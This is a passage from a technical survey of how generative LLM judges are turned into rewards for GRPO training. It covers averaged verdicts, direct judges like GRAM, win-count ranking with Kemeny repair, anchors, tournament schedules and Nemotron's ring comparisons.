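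In their best-known result, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% with a single solution to 93.4% when the judge chose among several, so only part of the gain can come from averaging over traces. On college-level maths questions, choosing among 32 solutions by the judge's averaged score gave a correct answer 56.1% of the time, against 53.0% with a scalar model, but the judge beat the scalar model even with a single trace.

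Two of their worked examples suggest that nearly all the spread in the averaged scores comes from disagreement between traces. One wrong solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units, and its averaged score was 0.2498. Another makes an algebra mistake and got 0.438. If each trace gave a probability near 0 or 1, 8 "Yes" verdicts out of 32 would produce about 0.25, and 14 out of 32 would produce about 0.4375. The match could be a coincidence. The scalar model gave the same two solutions 0.84 and 0.83.

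Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, averaged ratings instead of verdicts. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, has 27 billion parameters. It reads all the candidate responses together, writes its own criteria for the prompt, critiques the responses, and rates each from 1 to 10. The score of response $i$ is the sum of its ratings over $k$ traces:

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}$$

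GRPO can use the sum of the scores from $k$ traces instead of their mean, because the factor $k$ cancels when rewards are normalized. Summing makes the scale finer. One trace allows 10 different scores, eight allow 73 (from 8 to 80) and 32 allow 289. The sum also includes how far apart two responses score in each trace. If one response gets 8, 7 and 8 in three traces and its rival gets 7, 7 and 8, the first leads narrowly, by 23 to 22. Liu and colleagues similarly argue that majority votes between two responses may miss subtle differences, because a vote doesn't record how much better one response is and doesn't allow a tie.

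The table shows accuracy averaged over four benchmark scores. The pairwise judge and the critique model share a base model and were trained on compatible data.

| Method | Greedy, 1 trace | Sampled, 1 trace | 8 traces | 32 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM, summed ratings | 69.9 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, summed ratings after filtering | – | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |
| Pairwise judge, plain votes | 67.8 | 67.0 | 67.6 | – |
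| Pairwise judge, votes weighted by token probability | – | – | 68.1 | – |
| Written critique, then a score from a numeric layer | 68.7 | 68.5 | 68.8 | – |

The team reports a gain of 2.7 points from eight traces, measured against one sampled trace. But a sampled trace scores 2.0 points lower than greedy decoding, the judge's ordinary output, so the gain over greedy decoding is 0.7 points with eight traces and 1.1 with 32. For the pairwise judge, eight plain votes don't make up for the loss from sampling.

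Filtering the traces helped more. The team trained a scalar model to predict whether a judgment is correct, then summed the ratings from only the highest-scoring half of the traces. With 32 traces, this scored 1.8 points higher than the plain sum. Keeping only 8 of the 32 worked almost as well (72.7), and keeping just one still gave 71.5. Some traces are evidently much better than others, but a plain average weights them all equally.

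The small gains from plain averaging mean that most of the judge's errors aren't random. If a wrong verdict came from one unlucky trace, the other 31 would usually outvote it. An accuracy of 71.0% after 32 traces implies that the judge consistently gets most of the remaining 29% of comparisons wrong. Averaging could also do little for the critique model, because its numeric scores hardly changed between samples, even though its critiques changed a lot.

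These benchmarks only test whether the best response gets the highest score, so they may understate what averaging does for GRPO, which also uses the margins between scores. However, DeepSeek-GRM's training rewarded the model only for scoring the best response highest, not for keeping the lead small when that response was only slightly better.

### A judge that answers directly

The other route is to have the judge state its verdict immediately, without reasoning first, and read the probability from that token. Wang, Gan and colleagues built the judge *GRAM* for this. They trained it in two stages from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using 400,000 response pairs for each.

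The first stage uses no preference labels. The model sees a prompt $x$ and learns to generate both responses to it, one after the other:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pre}} = -\log \pi_\phi(y_a \mid x) - \log \pi_\phi(y_b \mid x, y_a)$$

The second term trains the model to predict one response given the other, which the team argues teaches it how responses to the same prompt relate. This stage needs only pairs of responses, which a language model can easily produce. In the second stage, the model learns to predict the annotator's label, "A" or "B", as the next token.

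That second stage uses label smoothing. Instead of pushing all the probability onto the annotator's choice, the loss asks for a fraction $\epsilon$, here 0.1, on the other label. With logits $z_A$ and $z_B$, and "A" as the annotator's choice, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(z_A - z_B) + \epsilon\,(z_A - z_B)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss from before, and the second is a charge on the gap between the logits.

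| Gap between logits | Probability of "A" | Loss without smoothing | Loss with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Without smoothing, a wider gap always lowers the loss, so training keeps pushing towards saturation. Smoothing puts the lowest loss at a probability of 0.90, and the loss rises beyond that point.

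This smoothing distorts margins less than the clamping in *Constitutional AI* does. If a share $p^*$ of annotators prefer A and each label comes from one annotator, the probability that minimises the smoothed loss is $0.1 + 0.8p^*$. Unanimous pairs get 0.90, pairs with a 60/40 split get 0.58, and even splits get 0.50. All margins shrink by the same factor, which GRPO cancels. Clamping to 40–60% would give 0.60 for both the unanimous pair and the 60/40 pair. A real judge would only approximate the smoothed probabilities, and the team tested how smoothing affects accuracy, not the spread of probabilities, so its value for margins is an inference from the formula.

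*GRAM* scores a response by comparing it with a reference response in both orders and averaging the two results, as described earlier. During policy training, the reference is the policy's greedy output. To rank a list, *GRAM* picks one response at random as the reference and gives it a score of 0.5.

The table shows the accuracy of models that the team trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same preference data. None of the models generates reasoning before its judgment.

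| Model | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Judge trained on labels only | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| *GRAM* | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

HHH-Alignment tests judgments of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Most of *GRAM*'s advantage over the plain judge seems to come from the first stage. Removing that stage lowered the RewardBench score by 3.9 points, while removing label smoothing from the smaller model lowered it by 1.5.

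*GRAM*'s scores also stayed more reliable when the team used them to choose among many responses. The team had each reward model pick the best of up to 244 responses, then evaluated the picks with a separate model trained on other preference data. *GRAM* largely avoided the decline seen in the other reward models, whose picks began to get worse beyond roughly 50 candidates, a sign that they were choosing responses they had overrated.

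*GRAM* does not compare its direct judge with a reasoning judge trained on the same data. The best reasoning judge from Mahan and colleagues, also an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 81.9% on RewardBench, but it was trained on different data. *GRAM* therefore shows that a direct judge can be good, but not whether reasoning would have improved it. The judge in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, which checks responses against reference answers, also learns without written rationales.

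### What the reasoning is worth

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) compared the same judges with and without reasoning. They used three small Qwen3 models without further training. These models have a "thinking" mode that can be switched on or off. Each judge saw every RewardBench pair in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points at all three sizes. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters. The last two columns show how often its verdict stayed the same when the team swapped the responses in a sample of pairs.

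| Category | Accuracy without thinking | With thinking | Same verdict without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| Difficult chat | 60.1 | 78.8 | 72.8 | 80.0 |
| Safety | 84.2 | 87.7 | 88.9 | 93.4 |
| Reasoning | 77.1 | 96.1 | 76.4 | 96.4 |

The thinking judge was also harder to mislead. When another model padded the worse response, the judge kept its verdict in 83.5% of cases with thinking and 73.9% without. This matters for reinforcement learning because a policy soon learns to write longer responses if the judge favors them. Claims that most people prefer one response, or that a human expert wrote it, also changed fewer verdicts on average with thinking.

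These results seem to conflict with those of Wang, Zhang and Choi, who found that direct answers were often more accurate and that severe position bias was more common with reasoning. Most of their judges weren't trained to reason and wrote short explanations, while Qwen3 learned to reason at length before anyone used it as a judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi's direct judges also did best when the score was the mean of the distribution, whereas Jayarao and colleagues counted only the verdict the judge wrote. Jayarao and colleagues showed that thinking helps a judge choose the better response more often, but they didn't test whether the direct judge's probabilities contain better margins.

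It also isn't a clean test of answering immediately, because the team's compute figures imply that the judges still generated some text with thinking off. For the largest model, this was roughly 14 to 28% of the amount generated with thinking on. A judge limited to one token might do worse, though training like *GRAM*'s could make up for that.

Changing the prompt can recover some of the lost accuracy. Adding a reference answer from a stronger model raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy without thinking by about 6 points and used 1.4 times the compute. Adding a written rubric raised it by about 5 points, and accuracy on safety was 95.3% with the rubric, compared with 87.7% with thinking. Combining several verdicts without thinking used three times the compute and added less than one point, which again suggests that most errors are consistent.

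### Choosing between the two routes

The two routes require very different amounts of compute. The table counts judge calls for one group of eight responses, assuming 1,000 tokens per trace, which is about the average for the reasoning judge that CAMEL was compared with.

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, both orders | 16 | 16 |
| One trace per response, one order | 8 | 8,000 |
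| Eight traces per response, four in each order | 64 | 64,000 |
| 32 traces per response, 16 in each order | 256 | 256,000 |

The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in token counts, because every call also has to process the prompt. Jayarao and colleagues estimate that a judgment with thinking takes only 1.8 times the compute of one without. The traces for a comparison can also run in parallel, and Liu and colleagues expect eight of them to add little delay. They still consider the compute that generative judges need an obstacle to large-scale use in reinforcement learning. A judge like theirs rates the whole group in one prompt, so eight traces take only eight calls. However, each trace then has to cover all eight responses, and each rating may depend on the rest of the group.

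For ordinary chat, a direct judge is the sensible default. Thinking added one point of accuracy there, and the thinking judge was right where the direct judge was wrong in only 2.7% of pairs, compared with 16.6% on the reasoning questions. Several traces are therefore easier to justify for maths, code and other responses that need checking. A developer can run a small test of whether they will help by sampling eight traces for each of a few hundred comparisons. If the traces all agree on nearly every comparison, averaging will only reproduce the saturated score.

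The developer could also use the judge calls to score more responses. Scoring 64 responses once each takes as many calls as scoring eight responses eight times each, and single scores are noisy but correct on average. The policy then has to generate 56 more responses per prompt, so this makes sense mainly when the policy takes little compute to run compared with the judge.

Jayarao and colleagues suggest that the judge answer directly in easy cases and reason first in hard ones. In GRPO, the judge should use the same method for all responses to a prompt. If it scores one response at 0.70 directly and another at 0.99 after reasoning, the gap may come from the scoring method alone, and the policy would learn from it as a difference in quality.

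## How can rewards be built from comparisons alone?

Saturation makes the verdict probability a poor score, but the verdict itself is still usable. Ranking-based reward construction, which Wang and colleagues propose in *RRC*, uses only the judge's choice of winner. The judge can reason for as long as it needs, and each response's reward is the number of comparisons it wins. In self-competitive ranking, each response is compared with the other responses in its group. In anchor-guided ranking, it is compared with a fixed set of anchor responses from another model.

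### Wins within the group

Self-competitive ranking pairs every response in the group with every other. The judge compares each pair, with the slots assigned at random, and the reward for response $y_i$ is

$$r(x,y_i) = \alpha \sum_{j \neq i} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i \succ y_j]$ is 1 if $y_i$ beats $y_j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ is a scaling factor. Wang and colleagues use groups of eight responses and set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a response that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.5.

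A reasoning judge can reach different verdicts on the same pair, so the developer can also run each comparison several times and take the majority verdict. The main experiments use either one vote or eight. Eight is slightly awkward because it allows ties, which an odd number would avoid. If the judge is equally likely to pick either response, 27% of eight-vote counts end 4–4, and the published pseudocode then favours whichever response comes first in the list, unless other comparisons have already settled the order.

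The pseudocode also differs from the formula. It turns the wins into a strict ranking, then rewards each response according to the number of responses ranked below it. The two give the same rewards when the verdicts are consistent, but the verdicts often won't be.

### When the verdicts contradict each other

Suppose the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking of the three is consistent with all three verdicts. Each response has one win, so the formula gives them equal rewards.

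Such a cycle can come from noise, when chance variation in the reasoning trace reverses a verdict, or from the judge changing its criteria from pair to pair. For example, the judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter. More votes make cycles caused by noise rarer, but have little effect on cycles caused by changing criteria, because the judge would give the same three verdicts each time.

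Wang and colleagues repair cycles with a method based on the Kemeny rule, which comes from the theory of elections. The rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of votes for $y_i$ over $y_j$, a ranking's disagreement is

$$\sum_{i \text{ ranked above } j} w_{ji}$$

Three responses can form a cycle, for example when A beats B by 7 votes to 1, B beats C by 6 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 3. The three responses have six possible rankings.

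| Ranking | Votes it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 |
| C, A, B | 3 + 1 + 6 = 10 |
| B, C, A | 2 + 3 + 7 = 12 |
| A, C, B | 5 + 1 + 6 = 12 |
| B, A, C | 7 + 2 + 5 = 14 |
| C, B, A | 6 + 3 + 7 = 16 |

The rule gives the ranking A, B, C, which overrides only the closest of the three results. The number of possible rankings grows very quickly with group size, so Wang and colleagues use a greedy shortcut. It first fixes the order of the pair with the most lopsided vote (A above B, by six votes), then the next (B above C, by four). Together these put A above C, so the shortcut discards the 5–3 vote for C over A. The rewards for A, B and C are $2\alpha$, $\alpha$ and 0, and the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22.

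The proof that the ranking agrees with as many votes as possible applies to the exact Kemeny rule, not to the greedy version, which doesn't always find the best ranking. For a group of eight, the greedy version is hardly necessary, since a computer can quickly check all 40,320 rankings.

A strict ranking may also be the wrong output for a cycle. Adding up the votes instead would give A 10, B 7 and C 7, with advantages of 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. A still leads, and B and C tie, which seems fair because the judge prefers B to C directly but C does better than B against A.

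In the ablation, removing the repair lowered the policy's AlpacaEval 2 score by 0.6 points with a 3-billion-parameter judge and 1.9 points with an 8-billion-parameter one. On MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, the losses were 1.3 and 1.5 points. These differences are small enough that repeated training runs might not all show a benefit from the repair. If the code follows the pseudocode, the version without the repair also puts responses with equal wins in a strict order, so the ablation compares the repair with arbitrary tie-breaking rather than with the plain formula.

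Wang and colleagues don't report how often their judges produced cycles, but a simple calculation suggests that noise alone could produce many. If a judge picks the better response of any pair with probability $p$, independently each time, then three responses form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. A group of eight responses contains 56 sets of three, so it would have $56p(1-p)$ such cycles on average.

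| Probability of a correct verdict | Expected cycles among 56 sets of three |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 11.8 |
| 0.80 | 9.0 |
| 0.90 | 5.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.6 |

Real judges should do better than this, because responses that differ greatly in quality are easier to tell apart. Taking nine votes per pair also helps, raising a judge's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.90 and cutting the expected number of cycles by more than half.

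A developer who has compared all pairs can measure the rate without any further judging. If response $i$ has $w_i$ wins in a group of $m$, the number of three-way cycles is

$$\binom{m}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

In a group of eight with a consistent ranking, the wins are 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0, so the sum in the formula is 56 and the result is zero. Logging the result with one vote per pair and again with nine would show how much of the inconsistency is noise. Cycles that remain after many votes probably come from changing criteria.

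### Do win counts show margins?

Wang and colleagues say that win counts meet both of their requirements for a reward, order and margin. For margin, they argue that a much better response will beat more rivals, so the gap in wins will be larger.

When the judge is consistent, win counts don't measure how much better one response is than another. A consistent ranking of four responses always gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins, so the advantages are always 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the best response is much better than the next or only slightly better. The difference in wins between two responses depends on how many others rank between them, which is weak evidence of how far apart they are in quality.

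The table shows a group in which one response is far ahead of the other three, which are almost equal. In the last column, each response gets its share of the judge's votes in every pairing instead of a whole win or nothing, assuming the votes split as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

| Response | Hidden score | Advantage from hidden scores | From win counts | From vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
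| First | 3.0 | 1.73 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Second | 0.2 | −0.50 | 0.45 | −0.47 |
| Third | 0.1 | −0.58 | −0.45 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0.0 | −0.66 | −1.34 | −0.68 |

Win counts reinforce the second response, even though it is below the group's average, and penalize the fourth three times as much as the third, even though the two differ by only 0.1. Vote shares give almost the correct advantages.

Single verdicts carry some information about margins because they are noisy. If the judge picks the second response over the third only 52% of the time, their wins will be nearly equal on average over many groups. A majority vote removes the information about margins along with the noise, so the more votes the developer takes, the closer the rewards come to evenly spaced ranks. Adding up each response's shares of the votes, instead of counting majority wins, would keep that information without extra judging.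 It wouldn't help with a judge whose traces all agree.

The pseudocode bases rewards on each response's place in a strict ranking, so every group of eight gets the same eight rewards and the same eight advantages, from 1.53 down to −1.53. In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one policy on win rates and another on the ranks alone, and the two had nearly the same average score on four benchmarks (61.79 and 61.49). We would expect this if win rates contain little information beyond the ranking.

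Even spacing prevents differences in the fourth decimal place from determining the size of an update, as they do with a saturated probability. But it also makes a group of eight nearly identical responses change the policy as much as a group that ranges from excellent to useless. With a plain win count, the developer can reduce this effect by letting the judge declare a tie and counting it as half a win, as Shen and colleagues do. If every pair ties, all the advantages are zero.

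The total number of wins in a group is also constant. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 comparisons, each with one winner, so the mean is 3.5 wins per response, or a reward of 0.35, throughout training. The mean reward therefore stays flat however much the policy improves, and the developer needs a separate measure of progress. Wang and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100 steps and compared its answers with GPT-4o's on 500 validation prompts.

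The scaling factor $\alpha$ matters only when there is another reward, such as the one Wang and colleagues add for correct formatting when the policy reasons before answering. For example, if the best of four responses breaks the format and the others follow it, $\alpha$ determines whether the best response still gets the highest total reward.

| Response | Wins | Format reward | Advantage with factor 0.1 | Advantage with factor 10 |
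|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 0 | −1.70 | 1.31 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | −0.44 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | −1.36 |

With a factor of 0.1, one formatting mistake outweighs any number of wins, while with a factor of 10, GRPO reinforces the mistake. Once all the responses follow the format, the extra 1 is the same for every response and the factor cancels again.

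### Keeping the strength of each preference

Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Think-RM*, keep more of what the judge reports about each pair. One version of their judge gives a strength from 1 to 3 as well as a winner. They enter the result in a table with one row and one column per response, where $d_{ij}$ is the strength with which response $i$ beat response $j$, and $d_{ji} = -d_{ij}$. For a group of $G$ responses, the advantage comes straight from this table, without a reward for each response in between:

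$$A_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sqrt{\frac{G}{2(G-1)} \sum_{i,j} d_{ij}^2}}$$

The formula follows from GRPO's own. If every $d_{ij}$ were exactly the difference between two rewards, the average of row $i$ would equal response $i$'s reward minus the group mean, and the denominator would equal the standard deviation. The published formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator.

Suppose the judge strongly prefers the first of four responses to each of the others (a strength of 3) and has only slight preferences among the rest (a strength of 1). The first row adds up to 9, and the others to −1, −3 and −5. The advantages are 1.42, −0.16, −0.47 and −0.79, so the second response is no longer rewarded for being the best of the three weaker ones. If all six preferences were slight, the advantages would be 1.06, 0.35, −0.35 and −1.06.

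The strengths can't always be differences between rewards. If the first response beats the second by 3 and the second beats the third by 3, the first should beat the third by 6, but the scale stops at 3. Contradictory verdicts also break the assumption, but the formula handles them fairly well without a separate repair. In a cycle of three equal preferences, every row adds up to zero, so the contradiction gives GRPO no training signal. In a larger group, a cycle cancels out of the row sums but still enlarges the denominator, which makes the whole update smaller.

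A second version of the judge names only the winner. Hong and colleagues then use the length of its reasoning trace as a measure of confidence, and set the strength to 1 divided by the number of tokens. A verdict after 500 tokens counts four times as much as one after 2,000, on the assumption that the judge reasons longer when the responses are close in quality. This avoids the problem of saturated probabilities because it doesn't use the verdict token's probability. But a trace may also be long because the responses are long or hard to check, and those comparisons would then count for less even when one response is much better.

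To test the pipeline, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy on 3,000 prompts, comparing all six pairs in each group of four responses. The baseline used the usual scalar reward model. Two generative judges wrote short traces, and each judged every pair four times. One was trained on explanations written by people and the other on explanations written by a model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for length.

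| Training | Corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.5 | 31.1 | 2,296 |
| Scalar reward model | 27.5 | 33.1 | 2,300 |
| Short traces, human explanations | 31.9 | 40.3 | 2,430 |
| Short traces, model explanations | 31.7 | 41.1 | 2,408 |
| Long traces, winner only | 31.6 | 47.2 | 2,838 |
| Long traces, strength from 1 to 3 | 31.9 | 42.7 | 2,574 |

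All four policies trained on comparisons beat the scalar baseline by about four points after the correction. But the experiment changes both the reward model and the method of converting its judgments into rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the conversion. Comparing these policies with one trained on the same judges' verdict probabilities would have separated the two effects.

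The results also provide no evidence that stated strengths are better than trace lengths. The winner-only judge has the highest raw win rate, but its policy wrote answers 24% longer than the starting model's, and the advantage disappears after the correction. The two long-trace judges also had different training sets (6,000 and 4,000 examples). On test pairs from the dataset that supplied the policy's training prompts, Hong and colleagues report that the long-trace judges were 65.0% accurate and the short-trace judges 64.4%. Because the judges are wrong on more than a third of these pairs, precise margins may not matter much.

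### Wins against anchors

Changing the opponents is another way to recover margins. In anchor-guided ranking, the developer samples $n$ anchor responses $a_1, \dots, a_n$ for each prompt from a fixed reference policy before training starts. Each of the policy's responses then earns a win for every anchor it beats:

$$r(x,y_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \succ a_k]$$

Voting works as before, except that a tied vote counts as a win for the policy's response. The method doesn't compare the sampled responses with each other, so no cycles can form and it skips the repair step.

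The number of wins divided by $n$ estimates the probability that the response would beat a random response from the reference policy. This probability doesn't depend on the other responses in the group. Similar responses will therefore beat similar numbers of anchors, while one excellent response in a group of four can beat 8 anchors when the others beat 1, 1 and 0. The average reward also rises as the policy improves, so it can be used to track progress, unlike wins counted within the group.

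However, the reward scale is uneven. With a consistent judge, the difference between two responses' rewards is the number of anchors whose quality lies between theirs. Most anchors are about average for the reference policy, and few are outstanding. If the anchors' quality follows a bell curve, an improvement near the middle raises the reward much more than an equal improvement near the top.

| Improvement in quality, in standard deviations above the reference policy's mean | Extra anchors beaten, out of 8 |
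|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 2.7 |
| From 1 to 2 | 1.1 |
| From 2 to 3 | 0.2 |

Once most of the policy's responses beat every anchor, those responses all get the same reward, so GRPO has no differences between them to learn from. A weak reference causes the same problem, but with eight anchors it appears later in training because the best of them is usually well above average.

Adding anchors from the same source raises the ceiling slowly. The best of eight is on average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 256 about 2.8. In the experiments, most of the benefit came from the first 8 or 16 anchors, and results with 256 were about the same or slightly worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the extra anchors were too similar. A few anchors from a stronger model would probably raise the ceiling with much less computation.

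Refreshing the anchors from the current policy would also keep the comparisons close, but Wang and colleagues argue against it. The anchors would improve along with the policy, so the reward for the same response would fall over time. They call this a moving target and derive the extra term it adds to the gradient.

The argument seems weaker than claimed. GRPO treats rewards as fixed numbers when it computes an update, so the extra term never enters the training. If rewards fall equally across a group, the drop cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. Self-competitive ranking also has the property being criticized, because it always compares a response with samples from the current policy. Fixed anchors do keep the practical advantages of any fixed reference.

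### How many comparisons each method needs

Comparing all pairs of $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, which grows with the square of $m$. *RRC* gives this formula but mistakenly describes its growth as $m \log m$. Anchor-guided ranking takes $mn$ comparisons with $n$ anchors, so if comparing all pairs took only $m \log_2 m$, eight anchors would save comparisons only in groups of more than 256 responses.

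The slip matters because the paper presents anchors as a way to make fewer comparisons, which is true only if the number of anchors, $n$, is smaller than $(m-1)/2$, where $m$ is the number of responses. Wang and colleagues call that the typical case, but their main experiments used eight responses and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28. With eight votes per comparison, the totals are 512 and 224. Eight anchors save comparisons only when there are at least 18 responses.

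The next table adds two schedules discussed below. It counts each comparison once, before any voting or swapping of positions.

| Responses in the group | All pairs | Eight anchors | Seeded knockout | Ring, or one fixed reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 64 | 14 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 128 | 30 | 16 |
| 32 | 496 | 256 | 62 | 32 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 512 | 126 | 64 |

Standard sorting algorithms need a number of comparisons that grows as $m \log m$. They rank eight responses with at most 17 comparisons, because they skip any pair whose order already follows from earlier verdicts. But they treat every verdict as final, so a single wrong one can misplace several responses. Comparing all pairs gives some protection against that, because each response's reward then depends on seven verdicts.

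### Tournaments

Sports organisers also have to rank many competitors with few matches. *ArenaRL* (2026) tests five of their solutions for training agents, language models that use tools such as map search to carry out tasks in many steps. Judging an agent means reading its whole record of steps, so every comparison takes a lot of computation.

Its preferred schedule is a seeded knockout. One of the eight responses is the policy's greedy output, and the judge first compares each of the other seven with it to produce the scores used for seeding. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, the second meets the seventh, and so on, which makes two strong responses unlikely to meet early. The loser of each match is eliminated. Responses are ranked by how far they got, with ties between those eliminated in the same round broken by average score from earlier matches. The reward falls in equal steps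 from 1 for the winner to 0 for the last, so this method also discards margins, even though the judge gives each response a separate quality score in every match.

The table compares the schedules on a travel-planning test with 250 queries. The win rate is the share of comparisons won against plans from strong commercial models. In the Swiss system, each round pairs responses that have the same record so far, and in double elimination a response is eliminated after two defeats.

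| Schedule | Comparisons for eight responses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | 16.4 |
| Each response against the greedy output | 7 | 27.8 |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3 |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2 |
| Seeded knockout | 14 | 32.5 |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9 |

*ArenaRL* concludes that the seeded knockout nearly matches all pairs with half the comparisons. The ranking of the schedules is plausible, but the test is too small to confirm it. A win rate of 33% on 250 queries has a standard error of about 3 points, so even the gap between 27.8% and 32.9% could be due to chance. All five schedules clearly beat the starting model. The judge compares every pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls for every schedule.

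A schedule with fewer comparisons allows larger groups, which may be its main benefit. With 16 responses, the seeded knockout takes 30 comparisons, about as many as comparing every pair in a group of eight, and the win rate rose to 41.8%. However, the policy has to generate twice as many responses. *ArenaFlow* (2026) uses the same tournament and then divides each response's advantage among its individual steps.

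Without seeding, the results of a knockout tournament depend on the draw. In a random bracket of eight, the second-best response has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and being eliminated without a win. Shen and colleagues describe another 2026 method, Tournament-GRPO, which addresses this by repeatedly shuffling the responses into new brackets and adding up their scores. Each bracket of eight takes seven matches, so four brackets take 28 comparisons, as many as comparing every pair once.

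Elo ratings, which chess players use, correct for the strength of the opponents instead. *Reward Reasoning Model* (Guo et al., 2025) includes both knockouts and Elo ratings. Every response starts with the same rating, and after each match the winner gains

$$K\,(1 - E), \qquad E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_{\text{loser}} - R_{\text{winner}})/400}}$$

points, which the loser gives up. $E$ is the probability of that win according to the two ratings before the match, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K = 32$, a win over an equal earns 16 points and a win over an opponent rated 400 points higher earns 29. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, updated one match at a time.

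Fitting Bradley-Terry scores adjusts for the strength of each response's opponents, which is useful when responses face different ones. If every response is compared with every other, the scores give the same order as counting wins. The fit can estimate how much better one response is than another when votes on a pair are split, but not when each pair gets a single verdict and the verdicts all fit one ranking. A response that has never lost has no finite best-fitting score, because a higher score always fits slightly better, and its Elo rating would mostly reflect how many matches it has played.

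### Rings and fixed opponents

The technical reports on NVIDIA's Nemotron models describe an even shorter schedule. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) used groups of 16 responses, and comparing every pair would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt. The team instead arranged the responses in a ring and compared each one only with the next, which took 16 comparisons. Each response appears once in the first position and once in the second, so position bias partly cancels.

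Counting wins would work badly here. Each response is compared with only its two neighbours, which are set by chance, so it can have only 0, 1 or 2 wins. The eighth-best of 16 responses has two weaker neighbours 27% of the time and would then tie with the best.

NVIDIA's judge avoids this by scoring the responses as well as comparing them. After reasoning about the pair, it rates each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 and gives the pair a ranking score $s_r$ from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). A response's reward is the average of its two helpfulness ratings. If both responses in a pair get the same rating, the tie is broken by adding $3.5 - s_r$ to the first response's rating and subtracting it from the second's.

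This can push scores too far apart. Two responses rated 4 with a ranking score of 2 end up with 5.5 and 2.5, a wider gap than if they had been rated 5 and 3. Still, the ratings preserve margins that a win count would lose, though using them assumes that the judge applies the same scale from one pair to the next. The ring needs few comparisons largely because it also uses these ratings.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes another compromise, in which one response is picked at random from the group as a pivot and the judge compares each of the others with it in both orders. A group of eight then takes 14 judge calls, compared with 56 for all pairs in both orders. The pivot's own reward is the average over all its comparisons. If the pivot is much weaker or stronger than the rest of the group, the others' rewards bunch together, as they do with any badly matched reference.

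NVIDIA's later reports use different comparison schedules. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), which used a judge built on the same model and trained in the same way, returned to comparing all pairs to ensure a high-quality signal. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) replaced the ring used for the earlier Nemotron 3 Ultra with a single fixed opponent, a response from Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, and scored responses by their average over several criteria. A single fixed opponent requires as few comparisons as a ring, and every response in the group is compared with the same one. This is anchor-guided ranking with one anchor. Counting wins alone would give only rewards of 0 and 1, so graded scores are needed to show how much each response wins or loses by.

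## Can a judge be trained to give usable scores?

Song and colleagues point out that a pointwise judge needs only 100 judgments to score 100 responses, whereas comparing every pair would take nearly 5,000.

Untrained models are often poor at scoring single responses, though. Song and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B rate responses from 0 to 10 and counted how often the better response in a pair got the higher rating. This happened 40.1% of the time on average across four benchmarks. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model probably often failed to produce a readable score. Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons before scoring, reached 73.8%.

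The obstacle to training is that human datasets consist mostly of comparisons, because comparing responses costs less than rating them singly. A developer therefore has to teach the judge to score one response at a time from labels that only record which of two responses is better.

### Rewarding scores that match the label

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains the pointwise version of its judge on preference pairs. The judge reasons about each response in a separate prompt, then rates it from 0 to 10. It receives a reward of 1 if the preferred response gets the higher score and 0 otherwise.

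This rule teaches the judge only to rank responses, since scores of 9 and 1 earn the same reward as scores of 7.1 and 7.0. It also gives both evaluations a single joint reward, even when only one is wrong. If the judge gives the preferred response a fair 8 and the rejected one an overgenerous 9, the reward is 0, so training discourages both evaluations.

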